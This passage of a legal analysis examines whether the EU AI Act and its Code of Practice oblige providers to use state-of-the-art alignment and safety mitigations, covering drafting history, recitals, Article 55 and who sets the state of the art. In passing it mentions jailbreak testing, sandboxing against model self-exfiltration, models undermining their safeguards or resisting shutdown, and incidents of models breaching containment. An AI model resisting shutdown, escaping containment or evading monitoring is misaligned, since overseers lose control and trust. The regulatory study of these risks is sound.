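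The possibility of a fine gives a court more reason to adopt the narrow reading. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court of Justice held that an authority needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis to impose a penalty, even a non-criminal one. A company facing a fine for using the second-best training method could fairly argue that Article 55(1)(b) does not clearly require the best one.

### The wide reading

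The wide reading starts from a gap in point (b), which requires mitigation but does not say how much. An interpreter therefore has to find the amount elsewhere.

Suppose a provider's tests show its model giving useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 40 of 1,000 attempts. The provider retrains the model with an old method and reduces the figure to 20. Competitors have published a newer method that costs about the same and would reduce it to 1. The provider has mitigated the risk in the literal sense by halving it. On the wide reading, it has still breached the duty, because mitigation cannot be adequate if the provider ignores a method it knows to be much better.

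The Court of Justice considers a provision's context and purpose as well as its wording, and it prefers an interpretation that makes the provision effective. Because the Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, it would be odd for it to require the best available tests "with a view to" mitigation but accept any mitigation, however weak.

The recitals give this some support. Under Recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" and take "appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle". Training is part of that lifecycle, and a provider can hardly mitigate risks continuously if it never looks at newer methods. Neither this recital nor the next uses the phrase "state of the art", but that proves little, because Recital 114 also leaves it out when discussing evaluations, even though the article includes it there.

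The wording of Recital 115 is more cautious. It provides for cases where a model causes a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks", which suggests that providers must make proper efforts but need not guarantee a result. For cybersecurity, it refers to "adequate technical and established solutions", which sounds closer to common practice than to the most advanced methods.

Some legal scholarship would help fill the gap. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's notions of the state of the art and acceptable residual risk to precaution, proportionality and the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, which comes from British workplace safety law, an employer must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost far more than it is worth. In the pathogen example, the principle would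 require the newer method, which adds a lot of protection at almost no extra cost. But acceptable residual risk is a term from the Act's rules on high-risk systems, so applying it to models needs further argument. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. The Commission could therefore ask for more, but a provider could object that it could not have known what was expected.

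The Act itself requires the state of the art only in evaluation, but some summaries of the law treat a wider reading as settled. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), the think tank's introduction to a policy memo, begins by claiming that the Act and the Code require the most advanced providers to meet the state of the art in safety and security. In their abstract for the memo, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) more accurately describe the requirement as coming from the Code's safety chapter and applying to its signatories.

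### How far the duty to mitigate goes

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 55, and specialists expect disagreement about the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Christoph Winter, the commentary's general editor, writes that many of the most consequential provisions can reasonably be read in more than one way.

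The narrow reading is nevertheless stronger on whether point (b) contains a state-of-the-art clause. The wording and several other articles count against such a clause, and the wide reading's best arguments show only that point (b) needs some standard, not that it has to be the state of the art. The standard could more easily be "appropriate", from recital 114, or "adequate", which Article 55(2) uses for the means of compliance that a provider outside the Code must demonstrate.

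Taken to its limit, though, the narrow reading would let a provider satisfy the Act with any measure that lowers the risk slightly, and a court is unlikely to accept that either. The Act will probably be read as requiring adequate mitigation, with the state of the art as evidence of what is adequate. The AI Office could then not object simply because a provider had fallen behind the best available method, as it could under a true state-of-the-art clause. It would have to argue that the remaining risk is too high and that the provider could reasonably have lowered it with a method it knew or should have known about.

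In the pathogen example, the AI Office would probably win because the better method is public and affordable, and the difference between 20 and 1 is hard to dismiss. The office would probably lose if the newer method reduced the figure only to 17, or if it had worked on one small model but had not been tried on a large one. So the first premise is false as a general statement about the Act, but a weaker version holds when a method is well known and clearly better and the risk without it is serious. Against Meta, the office would have to prove much more about the method than it would if Article 55(1)(b) contained the missing phrase.

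## Best practice, state of the art and appropriate measures in the Code of Practice

Signatories of the Code have promised more than Article 55(1) demands. They must use state-of-the-art methods to assess how dangerous their models are, but the promise that matters most for alignment, to make those models safer, calls for "appropriate" measures and does not mention the state of the art. Whether the first premise holds for signatories depends largely on what "appropriate" means.

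### Three definitions

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, the final text of July 2025, define three terms that people often use interchangeably:

- **Best practice** is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.
- **State of the art** is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and it "goes beyond best practice".
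- **Appropriate** means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative still.

Under the first two definitions, a method that all the leading developers use and consider the best is best practice, and the state of the art lies somewhere beyond it. Wide use therefore sets at most a minimum standard. For example, if every leading company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, it does not follow that refusal training is the state of the art, or that the Code requires it for that reason.

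Common practice may not even set the minimum standard, because providers must also accept the method as the best one. A company may use a training method because it is cheap or because customers like the result. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) uses leading AI companies' public documents to compare their voluntary commitments and practices with the measures in the Code's third draft. Such a comparison can show that a practice is common, but not that the companies consider it the best available.

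Other fields use "state of the art" differently. Under the ISO standard for medical devices, general acceptance makes a practice state of the art, whereas under the Code's safety chapter it places the practice below that level. The Code's copyright chapter also differs from the safety chapter. As reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, it requires signatories to respect certain copyright opt-out protocols if these are both "state-of-the-art" and "widely adopted by rightsholders". The safety chapter's glossary does not apply to the copyright chapter.

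On a literal reading of the safety chapter's definition, a method would stop being the state of the art once every provider had accepted it as the best, even though it worked as well as before. If nobody had yet invented anything better, the state of the art would be empty or would consist of untested research, which the AI Office is unlikely to insist on. It would be more sensible to treat best practice as the state of the art until something better appears, but the glossary does not provide for this.

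The definition of "appropriate" sets its own minimum, since none of the three routes it names is below best practice. A signatory that relies on a method its competitors have abandoned as inferior would struggle to call it appropriate. The word "necessary" helps the signatory, however. In EU law, a measure normally counts as necessary only if no less burdensome one would achieve the aim equally well. If the word has that meaning in the glossary, a method is not necessary when a less burdensome one achieves as much.

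### Where the Code demands the state of the art

| Part of the Code | What the signatory does | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment 1, Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | Writes a safety framework and keeps it current | State of the art |
| Measure 3.2, Appendix 3.2 | Evaluates the model and draws out its full abilities in tests | At least the state of the art |
| Measure 3.3 | Works out how the model could lead to harm | At least the state of the art |
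| Measure 3.4 | Estimates how likely and how severe the harm is | At least the state of the art |
| Appendix 3.3 | Tests whether its safety mitigations work | At least the state of the art |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitors the model after release | Appropriate |
| Measure 4.1 | Sets risk tiers and a safety margin | Appropriate |
| Measure 5.1 | Implements safety mitigations | Appropriate |
| Measure 6.2 | Implements security mitigations | Appropriate, with a list of measures |

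Article 55(1) applies the phrase "state of the art" to evaluation. The Code extends it to risk modelling, risk estimation and the safety framework but, like Article 55(1), does not apply it to mitigations.

The framework may offer a way to avoid this problem. It has to describe which mitigations the signatory would need at each level of risk, so one could argue that a framework with outdated mitigations is not state of the art. The argument would have been stronger under the second and third drafts, which required a state-of-the-art framework to incorporate the best-known procedures for mitigating risk. The final text omits that explanation and requires signatories to check at least once a year whether the measures in their framework are "appropriate", the same standard as in Measure 5.1. So a framework can probably be state of the art as a plan even if some of its mitigations are not.

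Appendix 3.3 has more practical effect because it requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques to test whether their mitigations work, including against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and against attackers who retrain the model. A signatory may keep an old training method, but must test it with up-to-date techniques. If the newest jailbreaks succeed, the signatory reports the results in its Model Report, the document on each model's risks that it sends to the AI Office around the time of release.

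### The eight examples in Measure 5.1

Measure 5.1 is the Code's main provision on safety mitigations. It gives eight examples, only one of which is plainly an alignment method.

| Example | Is it an alignment method? |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Partly. It is one if the aim is to prevent bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Removing texts about pathogens takes away knowledge instead. |
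| Monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs | No. The filter works around the model and leaves its weights alone. |
| Changing the model's behaviour, for instance by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests | Yes. |
| Staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users | No. This controls who can use the model. |
| Offering safety tools to other actors | No. |
| High-assurance quantitative guarantees about behaviour | Not in itself. A guarantee would establish how the model behaves, however the provider had trained it. |
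| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as identification and incident monitoring | No. |
| Emerging mitigations, such as transparent reasoning or defences against a model that undermines its other safeguards | Sometimes. A provider can train a model to reason legibly, but it can also monitor the model from outside. |

None of the eight safety mitigations is compulsory. The list begins with "Examples of safety mitigations are", and "and/or" joins its last two items. According to the glossary, "including" introduces items that a signatory must at least cover, but the drafters did not use that word here. A signatory could therefore comply by implementing only one of the listed mitigations, or one that is not on the list, provided that the result is appropriate and the remaining risk is acceptable.

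The Measure's opening sentence does use "including", to introduce a quality that mitigations must have. They must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the provider releases the model. This matters most for open models, because filters and vetted access offer little protection once the weights are public. The provider must then rely mainly on cleaner training data or on behaviour training that survives tampering. The alternative is to keep the weights private, and the Code lists withholding them at first as a mitigation. A provider determined to publish its weights may therefore have no practical alternative to a training-time method, although the Measure does not prescribe one.

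The type of risk also narrows the choice of measures. Samwald and colleagues list misalignment with human intent and with human values as possible sources of systemic risk, and they mention misalignment again when describing loss of control. A filter that catches instructions for making a toxin does little about a model that resists being shut down. Outside monitoring and restricted access might still contain such a model, so alignment training is not the only option even for this risk.

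Under Measure 7.1, signatories must state in the Model Report what they want their model to be aligned with, namely the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. They must also describe the training method in general terms, but they can choose which method to use.

### Security mitigations: adopt or match

The security rules are much more specific. Commitment 6 requires an "adequate" level of protection against theft of the model and unauthorised access to it, and Measure 6.2 requires appropriate mitigations "including" those in Appendix 4. The glossary's definition of "including" makes the appendix a minimum.

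Appendix 4 pairs each objective with specific measures. Signatories use multi-factor authentication, among other measures, to keep intruders out of the network. They encrypt model weights with at least 256-bit security in transit and, as appropriate, in storage. They also run background checks on staff who could reach unreleased weights, and isolate models in sandboxes so that the models cannot copy themselves out. A signatory can depart from a listed measure, for example because its infrastructure differs, but it must achieve the same objective by other means and justify the substitute in its Model Report.

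This is the middle degree of de facto requirement, in which whoever departs from the method bears the burden. The Code's drafters wrote this requirement into the text for signatories, while British and French regulators needed years of advice and fines to bring multi-factor authentication to roughly the same point under the GDPR.

The drafters could have written Measure 5.1 the same way. For example, an entry could have stated the objective of preventing help with biological weapons, named refusal training as the way to meet it, and allowed any substitute that achieved as much. The first three premises would then have needed little further argument. The drafters used this structure for security in the next commitment, so they seem to have left it out for safety deliberately.

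The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains in a note why it focuses on outcomes rather than a fixed set of safety mitigations. Some respondents had asked for more detail on which mitigations were necessary. The chairs answered that the field was still developing and had "few established solutions that are known to work", so a fixed set might become outdated or even counterproductive. A list was easier to defend for computer security, which has decades of experience with passwords, encryption and staff vetting.

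### How the wording changed between drafts

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) said little about how good mitigations should be. Signatories would match each level of risk to "proportionally necessary" safety and security measures. The draft already set a high standard for evaluations, which were to be "best-in-class".

The second draft, which participants could comment on until 15 January 2025, added the phrase "state of the art" to the commitment on safety mitigations. Signatories would ensure that their safety mitigations were state of the art, and would follow AI Office guidance where it existed. According to the draft, state-of-the-art mitigations incorporate the best-known procedures but do not always reduce every risk as far as possible. The draft encouraged signatories to consider any benefits lost because of a mitigation. It also listed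 six kinds of mitigation, which signatories were only "encouraged to consider".

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) was firmer. Signatories "shall implement state-of-the-art technical safety mitigations" that are proportionate to the risk and best mitigate unacceptable risks in particular. If the final Code included that sentence, a signatory's duty to meet the state of the art would clearly extend to mitigation.

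The final text, published four months later, dropped the sentence. Commitment 5 and Measure 5.1 now refer only to appropriate mitigations, and the number of examples has grown from seven to eight. The second and third drafts contained notes on many of their changes, but the final text has none, so the reason for the deletion is unclear. The chairs' statement on the final version, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without linking either to this change. The Act itself may have been one such constraint, since Article 55(1)(b) does not use the phrase, and a code meant to help companies comply with a law has little basis for demanding more than the law does.

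A signatory that wants to keep an older training method will point out that the drafters included a duty to use state-of-the-art mitigations in two drafts and then removed it. This is a good argument, and stronger than the similar one about the Act, because that one relies only on an omission.

However, the definition of "state of the art" also changed, which weakens the argument. In the third draft, a method was state of the art if the industry reasonably agreed that it reflected the forefront, or if AI Office guidance confirmed that it did. The final Code's "best practice" is close to a method that the industry agrees is the best available, and "appropriate" still seems to require at least best practice. Much of what the third draft required as "state of the art" may therefore remain in the final Code under another name. The AI Office did lose the power, which the earlier definition gave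 it, to settle whether a method is state of the art by naming it in guidance.

The detailed security measures, by contrast, became binding. In the third draft they were only "illustrative examples", after complaints that the second draft had been too prescriptive, and signatories instead had to reach a security level from a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. The final text dropped that level as a fixed target and turned the examples into a list that signatories must adopt or match. It also dropped "state of the art" from the security commitment, so both safety and security mitigations lost the phrase between March and July. In exchange, the final text added a sentence on safety mitigations to a recital.

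### What recital (a) adds

In recital (a) of the final chapter, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art. The exception is when a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. The second and third drafts had a milder recital, under which risk management should build on state-of-the-art measures. So although the drafters weakened the commitment, they strengthened the recital that helps to interpret it.

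The exception is narrow. A provider might conclusively rule out the risk of biological weapons for a model that fails even basic biology questions. It could hardly do so for a model that can give useful answers about pathogens and relies on a filter to block those answers, because every filter misses some. Read literally, the recital steers most providers towards the state of the art if they have a real risk to manage.

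Recitals usually cannot override the provisions they introduce, but this one only explains how signatories understand "appropriate", which is an open term. Under recital (i), signatories also agree to read the commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk and together with any AI Office guidance on the Act. A signatory that has recognised that best practice is often insufficient would find it awkward to argue that it is always enough.

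The word "often" still leaves room for appropriate mitigations that are not state of the art, since the glossary would otherwise have no reason to mention best practice as a way of being appropriate. Recital (c) adds that mitigation should be proportionate to the risk. Together, these passages create a presumption in favour of state-of-the-art methods that grows stronger as the risk becomes more serious. A signatory needs a good explanation for using a less advanced method on a model that could give substantial help to someone building a weapon, but may need very little explanation when the risk is minor.

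This interpretation also fits the drafting history. The drafters dropped a rule that safety mitigations must be state of the art, but kept the expectation that mitigations often will be.

### No release while the risk is unacceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add mitigations and reassess the risks before proceeding, and restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary.

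The model in the earlier example gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 40 of 1,000 attempts. The old training method reduces the figure to 20 and the newer one to 1. If the signatory has decided to accept no more than 5, after allowing for a safety margin, it cannot release the model with the old method alone. It could satisfy Measure 4.2 either by retraining with the newer method or by keeping the old one and adding a filter that catches 18 of the 20 remaining answers, leaving 2.

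The Measure therefore requires a result, much as an emission limit does for a power plant. It requires a particular training method only if nothing else achieves that result. It would do so here if the company published the weights, because users could then remove the filter and the figure would return to 20.

Unlike the power plant, the signatory sets its own limit. Under Measure 4.1, it must define measurable risk tiers for the four risks that every signatory must examine, and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. If it decided that 25 harmful answers in 1,000 were acceptable, the old method would be enough. The second draft had called for tiers on a fixed and comparable scale where possible, but the European Commission's third draft removed this because it conflicted with the flexibility that signatories had elsewhere in the same measure. The final text does not restore a common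 scale.

However, a signatory can't choose any number it likes. The safety margin must allow for the possibility that users will get around the mitigations, and the framework that contains the criteria must be state of the art. The AI Office receives the full framework and can compare it with those of other companies. A limit of 25 would be hard to defend if every competitor had settled on 5 or fewer. Tightening the standard for acceptable risk may therefore force better training more effectively than arguing about the training itself.

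### Reasons for choosing a method

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of why they chose any best practice, state-of-the-art measure or more innovative measure that they rely on to comply with the Code. They do not have to compile these reasons until the AI Office asks for them. Measure 7.3 separately requires the Model Report to describe every safety mitigation, its limitations and how it meets the requirements of Measure 5.1.

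Neither provision expressly requires reasons for rejecting other methods. In practice a signatory will find it hard to avoid giving them, because recital (a) raises the question of why it stopped at best practice. If a company's file records that it knew of a better method but kept the old one to avoid delaying a launch, the AI Office could easily use that against it. The company has a respectable defence if the file instead records that the newer method also made the model refuse ordinary questions from virologists, and that the old method with a filter lowered the risk by as much.

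Recital (f) supports the defence. In it, Signatories recognise that progress in safety includes targeted methods, such as ones that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine. A method that makes a model refuse many harmless biology questions may therefore be a poor candidate for the state of the art, even if it produces the fewest harmful answers.

### Equal results by other means

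Recital (f) also limits how far recital (a) can push a signatory towards one method. If a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, the innovation should count as an advance in the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. The provider then needs no exemption to use the alternative method, because that method is part of the state of the art.

The second and third drafts included a similar idea among their drafting principles, but it concerned improvements in "AI governance and evidence". The final recital applies the idea to AI safety and security in general, which clearly covers a choice between training methods and filters. The drafters thus allowed more room for substitutes in the same text that strengthened the expectation of state-of-the-art measures.

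The provider must demonstrate that the outcome is equal, and Appendix 3.3 requires state-of-the-art tests for this. The condition of greater efficiency is less clear. A filter that is as safe as retraining but costs more to run would not satisfy the wording of recital (f), although it could still be an appropriate mitigation under Measure 5.1. The AI Office would have little reason to penalise a company for choosing the more expensive of two equally safe options.

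The first premise therefore holds for signatories, with a qualification. Their duty to take appropriate measures covers mitigation, and where the risk is serious it usually calls for the state of the art, but they can meet it with any measure that demonstrably works as well. The AI Office can therefore ask a signatory why it did not use a more advanced alignment method and expect a reasoned answer, whereas with Meta it would first have to show that the remaining risk was too high.

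## Who determines the state of the art, and by what criteria

If the AI Office asks a signatory why it didn't use a more advanced method, someone has to decide which method is more advanced. Neither the Act nor the Code assigns that task to anyone. They also don't specify how to settle rival claims or when a new method raises the standard for everyone.

Before the Code existed, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised the definition of "state of the art" in the Commission's draft request for technical standards. It called the definition vague "to the point of being circular", because it was unclear whether standards had to follow the state of the art or determined it. Something similar could happen with AI models if a company defends a test by pointing out that its competitors use it, while the competitors use it because they think the AI Office expects it.

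### An answer based on scientific discourse

The most detailed proposal so far is an April 2026 memo by Eder, Oueslati and 15 colleagues, who discussed an early version at a workshop with specialists in AI and other high-risk fields.

In a memo published with an Oxford research group, The Future Society concludes that the state of the art has to be validated by the wider community of experts, including academics, civil society and independent specialists. The Code's definitions place the state of the art beyond best practice, and the two terms would mean the same thing if acceptance by providers decided both. In The Future Society's view, anyone can advance the state of the art, whether a doctoral student or OpenAI, if the evidence is robust. Robustness can be shown through peer review, reproduction by an independent group, or expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists'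 judgements.

The argument works well against letting providers decide. It is less conclusive in favour of the experts, because the Code refers to the forefront of research, governance and technology without mentioning expert agreement, and the forefront could lie inside a company that publishes nothing. A court could also weigh the evidence itself, as national judges do in data security cases. But judges and officials will usually have to ask experts where the forefront is, so the memo describes a sensible way to find it even if the Code doesn't prescribe one.

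### Availability, proportionality and verifiability

Eder and colleagues draw on precedents in EU law to propose three criteria for assessing a claim. A hypothetical test method shows how the criteria would work. Testing a model that refuses dangerous requests reveals little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. Suppose a university group therefore proposes that companies retrain a copy of each model until it stops refusing, and then test the copy.

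A method is available if providers can technically adopt it, which excludes methods that are only aspirations. The university group's method easily meets this test because every provider has its own model's weights and knows how to fine-tune them. The EU's rules on emissions and machinery set stricter conditions, including cost.

According to The Future Society, a method can count as available with only partial disclosure if publishing everything would create a security risk or make the method less effective. The university group could publish its instructions for retraining and scoring but withhold the questions about pathogens, which would also stop companies from training their models on the answers.

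Proportionality means that a method lies on "the optimal frontier of effectiveness and burden". Suppose a company can choose among four tests for the same danger:

| Test | Share of dangerous abilities it detects | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | €100,000 |
| B | 80% | €300,000 |
| C | 70% | €400,000 |
| D | 85% | €3 million |

Test C is excluded because B detects more for less money. The other three remain on the frontier because no cheaper test detects as much as any of them. The criterion therefore excludes wasteful methods but may leave several candidates. Eder and colleagues add that the precautionary principle justifies more demanding measures, even at greater cost, where risks are high or uncertain. That would favour D for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Someone still has to judge how serious the danger must be before five more percentage points of detection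 are worth ten times the price.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) connects precaution and proportionality to two of the Code's recitals and to a Commission communication from 2000. It also points to a part of the Code that makes the choice easier, under which companies run more extensive evaluations depending on the results of lighter ones. A company could run A on every model and D only after a worrying result, but A would miss 40 percent of the dangerous abilities.

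The memo, unlike the German scale, includes the burden in its definition of the state of the art, so a very expensive method might never qualify, however well it worked. A provider could then ignore the method without having to explain why the cost was too high for that provider.

Verifiability means that outsiders can check the claim. The university group would have to document its method, and another group would have to get similar results with it. This goes further than the GDPR's accountability principle, which does not require anyone to reproduce the results. This criterion is probably the hardest for the university group to meet, because it needs a company to give it access to a powerful model.

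*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, attempts a simpler version of this sorting. It treats knowledge of all its listed risks as part of the state of the art but labels some of the countermeasures "experimental". It uses the Commission's definition for standards, which is less demanding than the Code's. Under the Code's definition, an experimental measure might still qualify if the evidence for it is good enough.

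### How a method would become the official standard

Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to run a process that starts with monitoring, in which the office and its advisers look for gaps, such as a new risk that current measures do not address. Companies, academics and others would then develop measures to fill the gaps and share their evidence with the office and, where appropriate, with everyone else. Finally, the office would assess the measures against the three criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, and announce any change in the state of the art.

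Researchers would propose and test candidates for the state of the art, but an authority would choose among them. This would restore some of the power that the AI Office lost when the drafters changed the Code's definition. However, the memo's recommendation alone would not make an announcement binding on companies.

The Future Society also recommends a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. If the entries were dated, the register could help companies and the AI Office check which methods were listed when a model was released. The AI Office could hardly blame a company that released a model in March for missing a method added in May.

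### What providers control

Providers have most of the evidence such a process would need. They hold the unreleased models, training records and incident logs, and they write the safety frameworks that set their own limits for acceptable risk. Much of the Code also resembles what they were already doing. For most of the measures in the safety and security commitments of the Code's third draft, Stelling and colleagues found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies, though they did not assess whether the companies complied.

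The Future Society does not dispute this. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it and other groups warned that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, which officials can currently do little to check, and called for more capacity to verify them. Uuk also co-wrote the memo, which concerns how officials should determine the state of the art.

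The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can also call on the Scientific Panel. Under the regulation governing the Panel (EUR-Lex), members must be independent of every AI provider and are paid for tasks the Office requests. This independence protects their judgement but excludes the people who currently run the largest training projects.

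One can reasonably argue that providers should lead, because they know which methods work on the largest models, whereas a university may have tested a method only on a small one. Recital (f) of the Code's safety chapter says that the chapter should encourage providers to advance the state of the art, so the drafters expected providers to make some of the progress. But a provider that decides whether its own test is good enough has a financial interest in the answer. The provider-led view describes well how standards currently arise, but it fits poorly with the Code's definitions.

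### A public taxonomy of judgement calls

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that better science alone will not reduce providers' control over the standard, because some safety decisions look technical but depend on values, and additional experts would still apply criteria set by the companies.

One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. The choice can change a result considerably. A model that solves 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50 scores 30 percent if refusals count as failures, 60 percent if the tester leaves them out, and 80 percent if they count as successes. OpenAI chose to risk overstating the danger rather than missing it. Martino Lena considers this defensible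 but objects that nothing in OpenAI's report distinguishes it from a purely technical choice.

OpenAI's release of the same model, Astra, is another example. The company reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it and relied on the model's alignment as the main safeguard. It said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Experts can measure how much harder monitoring has become, but they cannot determine from that measurement how much loss is acceptable.

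As a remedy, Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, maintained by the AI Office, of the steps at which providers have to make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Providers would record each decision and the principles behind it. The office could then compare companies, see where their positions cluster and ask outliers for their reasons, but it would not prescribe the right choice. Lena wants the next revision of the Code to introduce the system and considers fixed safety standards too optimistic a goal because the technology changes so fast.

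The taxonomy would therefore make the evidence easier to use, but it would not determine the state of the art. If nine companies count refusals as successes and the tenth counts them as failures, the AI Office knows which company to question. But the majority's choice could become the standard simply because most companies made it, which would bring back provider acceptance in another form. All three of Martino Lena's examples come from public documents, so outsiders can already find some of these choices without a taxonomy, though with more work.

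### Disagreement, secrecy and lone adopters

Suppose half the experts think that testing a retrained copy reveals a model's true abilities, and the other half think that retraining distorts them. Under the memo's proposal, the Scientific Panel would give an opinion on such a contested claim and the AI Office would decide. This is a reasonable procedure if further experiments could settle the disagreement, though a provider could fairly ask to use either method until the results are in. If the experts disagree about whether it is worse to overstate a danger or to miss it, experiments will not help, but the taxonomy would at least show which choice each provider made. When providers decide for themselves, the disagreement may never reach the regulator, because each provider uses the method it prefers.

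A trade secret is harder to deal with. If a company has a much better method and keeps it secret, outsiders cannot verify it and competitors cannot adopt it, so it fails two of the memo's criteria. The exception for partial disclosure covers security risks and loss of effectiveness, not a wish to stay ahead of competitors. The official state of the art could then lag behind what the best company can do. The AI Office might learn of the method from confidential files and ask the company why it had not used the method on all its models, but the Office could not fairly hold other companies to it. A taxonomy could show that the company had made an unusual choice without revealing the method.

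A method that only one company uses can still qualify under the memo if the company publishes it and others confirm the results. If acceptance by providers were the test, the company's competitors could keep the method from becoming the standard by declining to adopt it. The memo's approach prevents this in principle, but competitors may keep some of that power in practice, because confirming that a training method works on the largest models requires trying it on another such model, and competitors own most of those. Access for outside testers also depends on the companies. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although its chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators a few days later.

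### What the AI Office and the Scientific Panel have done

By early December 2026, neither the AI Office nor the Scientific Panel had published a decision that any method is or is not the state of the art. They had not published a procedure for making one either. Some of their work comes close to what The Future Society recommends:

| Recommendation | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
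| Guidance on how to assess the state of the art | None |
| Secure channels for submitting evidence | Channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models, but none specifically for evidence about safety methods |
| A formal role for the Panel in contested claims | None; the Panel advises more generally |
| Regular use of expert networks | Workshops on outside evaluators |
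| A register of state-of-the-art measures | None |

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models.

The European Commission lists the Panel's main tasks as warning of systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and supporting market surveillance. The list does not include judging alignment methods. However, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a broader role that includes providing up-to-date insight into technical developments, so the AI Office could probably ask the Panel whether a training method works.

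So far the Panel has mostly helped with incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. The companies had to say how they had changed their safety practices in response. At its meeting on 23 November, the Panel discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations and several risks, including loss of control. The companies' answers could eventually help show which safeguards failed, but two companies' accounts of their own incidents are a narrow basis for a general standard.

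The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with signatories. In July 2026 they discussed clauses in safety frameworks that apply when a company wants to advance its own model in response to a competitor's release of a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* records the AI Office's view that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The office was willing to limit how far one company's lower standards could excuse another's, but it did not say which safeguards would be sufficient.

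The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, offers a more detailed model for official guidance. It interprets the Code's rules on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, based on their wording, context and purpose. It also draws on best practices from other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. The same approach would be harder to apply to alignment, because no older industry has had to train a model to follow human intentions.

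The closest public step towards determining the state of the art concerns evaluation. On 27 November the AI Office invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent testers get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* says the workshop will discuss "the current state of the art" in such evaluations. The office will combine the proposals in one document, on which participants can comment before the workshop. This process resembles the evidence-sharing that Eder and colleagues recommend, but the listed questions are about the testers' qualifications, access and right to publish, and none is about how a company should train its model.

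## Which alignment methods could count as required

No authority has ruled on any alignment method, so the candidates can only be judged on the published evidence. To satisfy the second premise, a method must be at least best practice in the Code's sense, and for a serious risk it probably has to be more advanced than that. The third premise requires that no other measure available to the provider lowers the same risk by as much. Leading companies already use most of the six methods below in some form, but often for commercial reasons, and the evidence that the methods reduce a systemic risk varies widely.

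### How providers describe their safeguards

Providers' statements about the Code are an obvious place to look for an agreed best method. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's safety practices match the Code and a Californian law. It has a section on safety mitigations and sets risk tiers for the four risks that every signatory must examine. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a July statement on the EU rules, cites the company's tests before release, its system cards (safety reports that accompany major models), its outside testers and its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), but does not name a training method.

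OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes several layers of protection: alignment, isolated environments for models in development, safeguards that block dangerous activity, and monitoring. A company that relies on layers can admit that each one is imperfect and still argue that together they are appropriate. This makes it harder for the AI Office to single out one layer. If a competitor's alignment training is better, OpenAI can reply that its monitoring compensates.

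But a company that leaves out a layer altogether will stand out. Twelve companies, including Meta, had published policies on the most serious risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The AI Office can compare these policies even if a company has not signed the Code.

### Fine-tuning a model to refuse

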